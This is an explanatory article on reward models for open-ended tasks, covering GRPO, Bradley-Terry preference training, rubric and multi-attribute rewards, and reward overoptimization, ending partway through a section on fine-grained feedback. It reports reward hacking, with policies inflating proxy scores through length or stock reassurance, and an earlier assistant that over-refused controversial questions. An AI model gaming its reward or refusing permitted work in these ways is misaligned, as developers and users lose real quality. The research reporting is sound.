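# Rubric-based and multi-objective reward models for open-ended text, and the limits of a single score

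## Training language models on tasks without a checkable answer

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that training can make the better ones more likely. Rubric-based reward models score a response against a written list of requirements, and multi-objective reward models score it on several qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers use both mainly for open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing essays and research reports. These tasks have many acceptable responses and no automatic check of overall quality.

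A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore add later training stages, usually including reinforcement learning, which requires a numerical score for each response. The model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is the algorithm's only information about what the developers want from a response.

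### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, 5,050. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For computer code, test cases can check the output instead. Training a model with these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that RLVR is useful only where a verifiable correct answer exists.

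Suppose a parent writes that her two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks whether she can wait until morning. There is no answer key to compare a reply with. A good reply tells her to have the baby examined promptly, explains that fever is more worrying at this age, and puts the advice where she will see it. Two good replies might not share a sentence, and a reply can be kind and clear but medically wrong. Spelling out what such replies should contain takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical answers, or nearly ten per conversation.

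Open-ended requests made up most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers. About 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. These were early users of one company's product, and the mix may look different now. Human judgments are also an imperfect substitute for an answer key, since the labelers whom the team had screened and trained agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

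The boundary between tasks with and without a checkable answer is not sharp. An essay assignment can include a word limit that a program can check. When only the final answer to a problem is checked, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still receive the full reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checkable case as a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer". This works mathematically, but in practice a program can decide whether two numbers match, while another language model usually judges whether a reply to a worried parent is clear and medically sound.

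### One training step

Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI illustrate the full training loop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt in a batch drawn from about 20,000 medical prompts (a parallel run used science prompts). A second language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, acted as the judge. In one version of the experiment, it marked whether each response met each criterion on a list, and a formula combined the marks into a single reward. The training algorithm then raised the probability of responses that scored well relative to the others and lowered the probability of those that scored badly, and the next step began with the updated policy.

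No step in this loop checks whether the advice would have helped a patient. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the algorithm optimises in place of the quality actually wanted. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use "proxy" for the score that a training judge assigns from a rubric. They explain that developers accept this proxy because the judge has to grade every response at every step, so it has to be cheap. They trained with gpt-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model at about 20 times the price, only for periodic evaluation. A stronger judge that evaluates the policy but never trains it is a reference judge (Yang and colleagues say "gold judge"). They acknowledge that its scores are still only an estimate of quality, though a better one than the proxy. It can reveal reward hacking, in which a policy raises the proxy without raising the quality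 that the proxy stands for.

### Why only differences within the group matter

The update in these experiments follows Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An algorithm cannot tell from a reward of 0.7 alone whether to encourage a response; it needs to know what reward to expect for that prompt. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate this, typically one of about the same size as the policy. GRPO does away with that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's mathematics runs, and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

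advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of its group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. One term in the objective limits how much a single step can gain by changing the policy, and another penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

Some invented rewards for a group of four responses show what the formula keeps and what it throws away.

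| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.141 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.141 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

From the first row to the second, every reward falls by 0.4, but the advantages stay the same because the mean falls by the same amount. A judge that scores every response lower by the same amount therefore trains the policy identically. When all four rewards are equal, the policy gets no training signal from that prompt, however good or bad the responses are. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. A GRPO reward therefore has to differ whenever the responses differ in quality, a requirement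 that *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists first among its design rules.

In the row with rewards of 0.71 to 0.69, differences of a hundredth of a point produce the same advantages as differences of a fifth of a point, because the formula divides by the spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias for right-or-wrong answers, where questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a small spread and so yield large advantages. On an open-ended task, the small spread may come from the judge's mistakes. If four replies to the parent are about equally good and the judge gets one minor point wrong, that mistake can affect the policy as much as a real medical error would in another group.

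Comparing responses within a group also requires scoring them all on the same criteria. Yang and colleagues randomly removed some criteria during training, but removed the same ones for every response to a given prompt. They argue that comparing the rewards would otherwise have been meaningless.

### From human comparisons to rubrics for each prompt

GRPO works with any source of rewards, and researchers have developed three main forms of reward for open-ended text. For the parent's question, a model trained on human comparisons or ratings might give a reply a score of 0.7 with no explanation. A reward model with a fixed list of attributes might give it 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.4 for truthfulness and 0.8 for honesty, and would use the same attributes for a poem or a tax question. A rubric written for this prompt would have a weighted item for whether the reply urges prompt medical attention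 and another for whether it mentions the baby's age. If the training method expects a single reward, a program then has to combine the attribute scores or rubric marks into one.

The earliest of these approaches used a single learned score. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language tasks such as summarisation. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to follow general instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further set of prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which of two responses they would prefer. Finally, the researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the fine-tuned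 model to produce responses with higher predicted scores. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the qualities combined in their score can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when a user asks for something harmful. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Labelers also recorded eleven yes-or-no facts about responses, including whether a response made things up or gave harmful advice. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, so these facts never entered the reward directly.

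In *Constitutional AI*, published at the end of 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles. They objected that RLHF typically relies on tens of thousands of human labels whose combined effect nobody can summarise. In their earlier work, crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all. Under the new method, a language model criticised and revised its own responses using a principle, and the researchers first trained the policy on these revisions. A model then compared pairs of responses, using one randomly drawn principle each time, producing 182,831 judgments of which response was less harmful.

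Bai and colleagues combined these judgments with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. The principles were open to inspection, but the reward was still a single learned score that didn't show which principle a response had broken. The team described its choice of principles as "fairly ad hoc" and thought that a wider group should redo the work. When trained for too long, the policy also began to add stock phrases of reassurance to its replies. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) later asked whether one general principle could replace the list. They concluded that it partly could, but that specific principles still had some value.

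By 2024, some researchers were building reward models that score several objectives, and others were putting written safety rules directly into the reward. Criteria specific to each prompt came mostly in 2025. HealthBench supplied physician-written rubrics for evaluation, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics generated by language models as training rewards in July, and *DR Tulu* (2025) applied prompt-specific rubrics to long research answers with citations. A year later, Yang and colleagues called this approach a standard way to train models where no verifiable answer exists. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents its simplest version, the fraction of criteria that a response satisfies, as background.

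In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as a set of expectations about quality set before any prompt arrives, and a rubric as the same kind of object adapted to a particular prompt. On this view, Constitutional AI is a forerunner of rubrics because it made the criteria explicit, although it did not tailor them to the prompt or keep the verdict on each criterion separate.

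*RubricBench* (2026) describes the move from single learned scores to judges that explain their verdicts, and then to explicit criteria, as steady improvement. It argues that single scores were opaque and rewarded length or a pleasing tone, that judges could invent their explanations afterwards, and that explicit criteria tie the reward to things a judge can verify. Its criticisms of the earlier methods seem fair, but its confidence in explicit criteria looks premature, since Yang and colleagues found policies that learned to score well on the training judge's rubric without writing better responses.

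### What is lost and what goes unchecked

As described so far, all these methods give each response a single number. The central question is what is lost and what goes unchecked when they combine many criteria into that number.

The invented group of four shows the loss. Two of its responses have a reward of 0.70 and an advantage of zero. One might urge the parent to seek care at once but use too much jargon, while the other might be very clear but leave out why the baby's age matters. The update treats them identically, although a doctor would distinguish between them.

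*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues that a rubric from a single general-purpose evaluator tends to omit whole dimensions that matter to people, and calls these omissions "dimensional blind spots." If the rubric for the parent's question has no item about urgency, a reply that recommends waiting until morning can earn full marks.

A total score can also be correct when some of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) examines judges that write their own criteria, compare two responses on each, and then name a winner. If training rewards such a judge only for naming the right winner, it can earn the full reward even when some of its claims about individual criteria are unsupported. The criteria also need testing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking whether they cover the task, stay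 stable when the prompt is reworded, and avoid rewarding irrelevant properties.

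## One score learned from comparisons or ratings

A network can learn to score responses from human judgments, without anyone having to write down what makes a response good. People either choose the better of two responses or rate each response separately on a scale. The network is usually a language model with a new final layer that converts the model's internal representation of the finished response into one number.

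### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Take two replies to the parent whose baby has a fever. Reply A is curt and tells her to have the baby examined now. Reply B is warm and detailed but says that waiting until morning is fine. A rater picks A. This choice contains no number, so training needs an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then

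P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the following loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Some invented scores show how it behaves.

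| r(A) | r(B) | Difference | P(A preferred) | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

Each comparison raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. When reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how many people would prefer A, which isn't the same as how much better they think it is.

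The second and fourth rows have identical losses, although every score in the fourth is five points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. The constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 for a medical reply and 1 for a poem does not mean that the reply is better than the poem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the scores of its best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test, and warned that a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

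GRPO subtracts each group's average score, so the constant has no effect on training. But it matters when a developer wants to discard every response below a fixed quality level, or to know whether all four replies to the parent are bad.

### Ratings and direct scores from a judge

Ratings fix the scale of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. Raters give each response a number, commonly from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the network's prediction. If the rater gives 4 and the network predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. Adding five points to every prediction would raise that loss to 17.64, so training keeps the scores on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues coded their ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful).

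A drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose two raters both think reply A is one point better than reply B, but a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4, while a strict one would give them 3 and 2. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the network learns to score A at 3 and B at 4, even though both raters prefer A. If either rater had compared the two replies, that rater's leniency or strictness would have cancelled out, as a constant added to both scores does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

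A developer can also skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model to act as a judge and rate the response. The prompt contains the user's question, the response and a description of the scale, and a program reads the number from the judge's output. This is easy to set up, but whole numbers are coarse. If the judge gives all 16 responses in a GRPO group a 4, the group provides no training signal. A developer can get finer scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so 70% on 4 and 30% on 5 gives 4.3.

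A model that compares responses well may not produce good scores for training. *RRC* (2026) compares a conventional scorer with a judge that states its preference in words, both built from the same preference data and the same three-billion-parameter language model. The judge ranked responses better but was less suitable as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning, where the reward was the probability of the words stating its preference. The paper's explanation is that the judge had learned to compare responses, whereas a reward has to grade them one at a time. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

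### Both kinds of label on the same responses

Until 2024, it was hard to say whether human ratings or comparisons worked better, because public datasets suited to one were not well suited to the other. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

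The comparisons contained information that the ratings missed. Preferences correlated strongly with differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90), but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training, on the other hand, throws away the annotator's "much better" and keeps only the direction of the choice. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of putting the strength back, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, clear or strong preference:

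- Margin: loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)
- Scaled: loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For a strong preference and a current difference of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. Scaling has the same effect as showing the network that pair three times. The margin version assumes that a strong preference should correspond to a difference of at least three points, but the annotators' instructions don't guarantee this.

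They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to score a better response above a worse one.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons with a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the form of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. That seems reasonable, although the differences are small and come from one dataset and one base model. The gain from using both kinds of label fits the finding that each contains information the other lacks.

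Some newer evidence suggests that the strength of a preference is worth recording. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 of their own comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that many slight preferences are close to random.

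Wang and colleagues also had to clean their labels heavily. Raw agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after they set aside outlying judgments and dropped pairs with no clear winner. The cleaned data give a sharper signal, partly because they no longer contain the cases where annotators disagreed.

### Where the criteria went

A person comparing the two replies to the parent weighs medical accuracy against warmth, detail and length without saying how. Suppose raters as a group behave as if accuracy were worth two points, warmth one point, and length half a point per hundred words. Reply A is accurate, cold and a hundred words long, so it scores 2.5. Reply B is wrong, warm and four hundred words long, so it scores 3. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that 62% of raters will choose Reply B, the dangerous one.

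The reward model is trained only on which reply won, not on these weights, and many other sets of weights would explain this one result equally well. With thousands of comparisons, training can separate qualities that vary independently, but it cannot easily separate those that usually occur together. If longer replies in the data also tend to be more accurate, a network that mostly measures length will predict the raters' choices fairly well, and a policy trained on its scores can then add length without adding accuracy.

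In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tried giving models some of these hidden qualities directly. They first trained ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four measurements of each response (its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how closely it matched the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. The text already contained all of this information, so the gain suggests that training on the choices alone had not extracted it well. The gain doesn't show whether raters were right to care about length, and a model that predicts their choices better may also reproduce their biases better.

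The mixture also depends on whether people or a model supplied the labels. A rival model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, beat Wang and colleagues' model on the hardest category of RewardBench, so they split the category by whether people or GPT-4 had decided which response was better. The two models were within 2.2 percentage points of each other on the human-labeled part, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied the labels. They suspect that the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data, which included judgments by GPT-4.

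Length is harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy against their best reward model, its average response grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. Its score on a test that corrects for length also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, which they took as a sign that the extra text was useful. But another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, graded that test, so the higher score could reflect a preference it shared with the reward model.

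### How accurate the scores are now

By 2025, the original RewardBench had become too easy to distinguish between the best reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. A model usually has to pick one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models that did well on the first benchmark typically scored about 20 points lower on the second.

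The highest average in their published results was 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with only eight billion parameters. Its results were very uneven.

| Domain | What the model has to recognise | Accuracy of the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | Correct refusal or compliance | 96.7% |
| Factuality | An answer without invented facts | 84.6% |
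| Ties | Several equally correct answers | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | A correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | Compliance with a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |

The figure for ties is a weighted score. To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" as a colour of the rainbow would train a policy to give less varied answers for no good reason.

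General-purpose language models used as judges scored somewhat lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so this ranking may no longer hold. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) still found that trained scorers did best on long responses, and that many strong language models ranked in the middle except on reasoning. This seems to conflict with *RRC*, where judges produced better rankings, but *RRC* compared two small models with identical training data, while the benchmark compared finished models of many kinds.

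Scalar models have continued to improve on harder tests. In results collected by *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring responses for their style. An older Skywork model more than three times its size scored 70.0. On the original RewardBench, the newer model scored slightly lower than the older one, 93.7 against 94.3.

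A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects responses better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to a range of test questions, and the quality of the chosen responses correlated strongly with benchmark score (0.87). They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest scorers barely helped because they had been built from a different language model than the policy. They concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

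Most of RewardBench 2 also concerns identifiable errors. Accuracy is much lower when the only standard is what a particular person wanted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, Skywork-Reward-V2 models matched the participants' choices 58.8% of the time on average and a language model judge 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that learned weights for 12 explicit features reached 72.8%. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference, so these figures cover unusually personal judgments.

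### A reward model for good writing

Writing is a better test of open-ended quality, since a story can follow every instruction and still be full of clichés. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on the work of professional editors instead of the votes of ordinary users. Their data paired 1,282 paragraphs written by language models with expert-edited versions. Each pair provided a comparison, with the edited version as the winner, and two quality ratings from 1 to 10. They used 1,000 pairs for training.

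The model was tested on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, four of them judged by experts. The version trained on both comparisons and ratings averaged 74.3% accuracy, against 73.4% with ratings alone and 67.7% with comparisons alone. A generic Skywork reward model scored 60.5%, despite having scored 93% on RewardBench. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the same year, scored 64.3%. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, worse than guessing, largely because it chose machine-written text over human writing.

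The average overstates how well the new writing model judges prose, however, because one of the five datasets pairs human texts with machine-written ones and always counts the human text as better. The model scored 99.8% there, but a commercial detector of AI-written text, which doesn't assess quality, scored 100%. On the other four datasets, the writing model averaged 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Skywork 53.0%. On the one dataset judged by ordinary users, the writing model scored 51.0%, about chance. Expert editors and the general public may want different things from a text.

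Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked the scores with nine experienced writers. Language models produced 100 drafts and then 20 edited versions of each. Without a rubric, the writers ranked each draft against a random edit and the highest-scoring edit. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of pairwise comparisons.

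Agreement rose with the gap between the scores. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Large gaps therefore carry information about quality, but GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which hides whether the gaps were large or small. The researchers used their model only to select among 20 candidates and did not train a policy against it.

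### What happens as a policy pursues the score

Selecting from 20 candidates is mild optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of much stronger optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

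The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point. It is zero if the probabilities of all responses are unchanged. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

At first, the proxy and gold scores rose together. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and both scores set to zero at the start, two simple formulas described the gold score:

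best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and returns to its starting value of zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000.

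The decline in the gold score means that the proxy's errors are more systematic, or more extreme, than simple, independent noise. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, picking the highest proxy score would partly select for upward errors. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

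They could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. A limit on K restricts how selective the policy can be in a similar way. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

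Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores. Log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. If the achievable gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies it by only about 1.4. All the labels again came from a reward model, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing responses without training a policy, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for human labels and reinforcement learning.

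## Reward models with a fixed list of attributes

A reward model can score a response separately on several attributes, using the same ones for every prompt. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia had people rate responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. The invented ratings below show how the two replies to the parent might score. Reply A is the curt one that tells her to have the baby examined, and reply B is the warm one that says waiting is fine.

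| Attribute | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 1 |
| Correctness | 3 | 1 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 3 |

This list of scores is called an attribute vector. B's medical error appears in the correctness row, whereas a comparison would record only that A won. Verbosity is harder to use because a high rating means only that the reply is detailed, which can be good or bad. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested attribute values, they requested maximum verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering a model without retraining it, uses the same dataset but lowers verbosity.

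### Who chose the attributes

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), published a month before HelpSteer, is a larger dataset with a different list of attributes. It contains 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means that the content agrees with the instruction and with known facts. Honesty means that the response expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, so a confident guess that happens to be correct could be truthful without being honest.

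Cui and colleagues said they chose these four attributes because they are distinct abilities that all matter, and that they split overall quality into parts to make GPT-4's task less ambiguous. To test whether the split helped, they trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on GPT-4's overall ratings. The first predicted human choices with 71.0% accuracy across four datasets, and the second with 69.9%. Most of that difference came from a single dataset. It may also have come from how the ratings were collected, because GPT-4 saw the four responses side by side when rating each attribute but one at a time when rating overall quality.

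Wang, Dong and colleagues distrusted GPT-4's ratings because nobody had established their biases, so they hired about 200 annotators in the United States, who rated 37,120 responses. They chose their attributes in reaction to an earlier dataset, Open Assistant, in which volunteers had rated quality, creativity and humor. In that dataset, creativity correlated only weakly with quality (0.34), and humor correlated slightly negatively with it (−0.10). Models trained on that data still gave answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy, and the new attributes correspond closely to these faults.

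Their reasons for individual attributes vary in strength. They argued that a response to any task must be correct and coherent for users to trust it. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer responses. Those last two reasons help explain what raters choose, but they don't show that complexity or length makes a response better. The team called the list "not exhaustive".

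A single attribute can also combine separate requirements. Under the rating instructions of *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to *HelpSteer*, a response earns full marks for correctness only if it contains no false information and leaves out no necessary detail. If a parent asks about a baby's fever, a reply that makes a false claim about fever and a reply that never explains why the baby's age matters therefore both lose points for correctness.

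### From nineteen scores to one

The reward model ArmoRM turns such ratings into a single reward. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it from eight datasets with ratings for 19 attributes. Ten attributes came from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and the others included safety, code readability and several overall grades. Helpfulness appears twice because people rated it for one dataset and GPT-4 rated it for the other, under different instructions.

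The researchers started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that most of them had helped train with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons between responses. They left it unchanged and fitted a linear layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into 19 attribute scores. Each dataset rated only some attributes, so the training loss skipped missing ratings. All 19 scores therefore come from the same representation, which earlier training had shaped to predict overall preference.

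Most of these scores turned out to correlate strongly with the verbosity score, and a weighted average of them would have rewarded length. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some verbosity from each score before combining them:

adjusted score of attribute i = score of attribute i − λᵢ × verbosity score

reward = sum over i of (weight of attribute i for this prompt × adjusted score of attribute i)

The researchers chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. A small network called the gate takes only the representation of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. They trained the gate on human and AI comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else fixed. The gate is meant to give safety a large weight for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly any for a mathematics problem.

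An invented example with two attributes shows both steps, with λ set to 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness.

| Score | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Correctness | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted helpfulness | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Adjusted correctness | 0.84 | 0.26 |

Suppose the gate puts weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness. Without the correction, the dangerous reply B beats A by 0.70 to 0.66, but with it, A wins by 0.58 to 0.40. If the gate had put 0.7 on correctness instead, A would have won even without the correction.

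The correction works only on average. Each attribute has one λ for all prompts, so a long answer gets the same penalty whether the user wanted a definition or an essay. The gate is more flexible because its weights change with the prompt. They depend on nothing else, so every response in a GRPO group is scored with the same weights.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Llama 3 reward model it was built on and 89.3 for an Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters. It improved on the Llama 3 model most in reasoning and the harder chat questions, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary chat. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attributes, because ArmoRM added new rating data, the length correction and the gate all at once.

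### Scoring parts of a response

ArmoRM gives each attribute one score for the whole response, so a low score for truthfulness doesn't locate the false sentence. A year earlier, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had tried scoring the parts, in a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. Annotators marked the errors in answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error:

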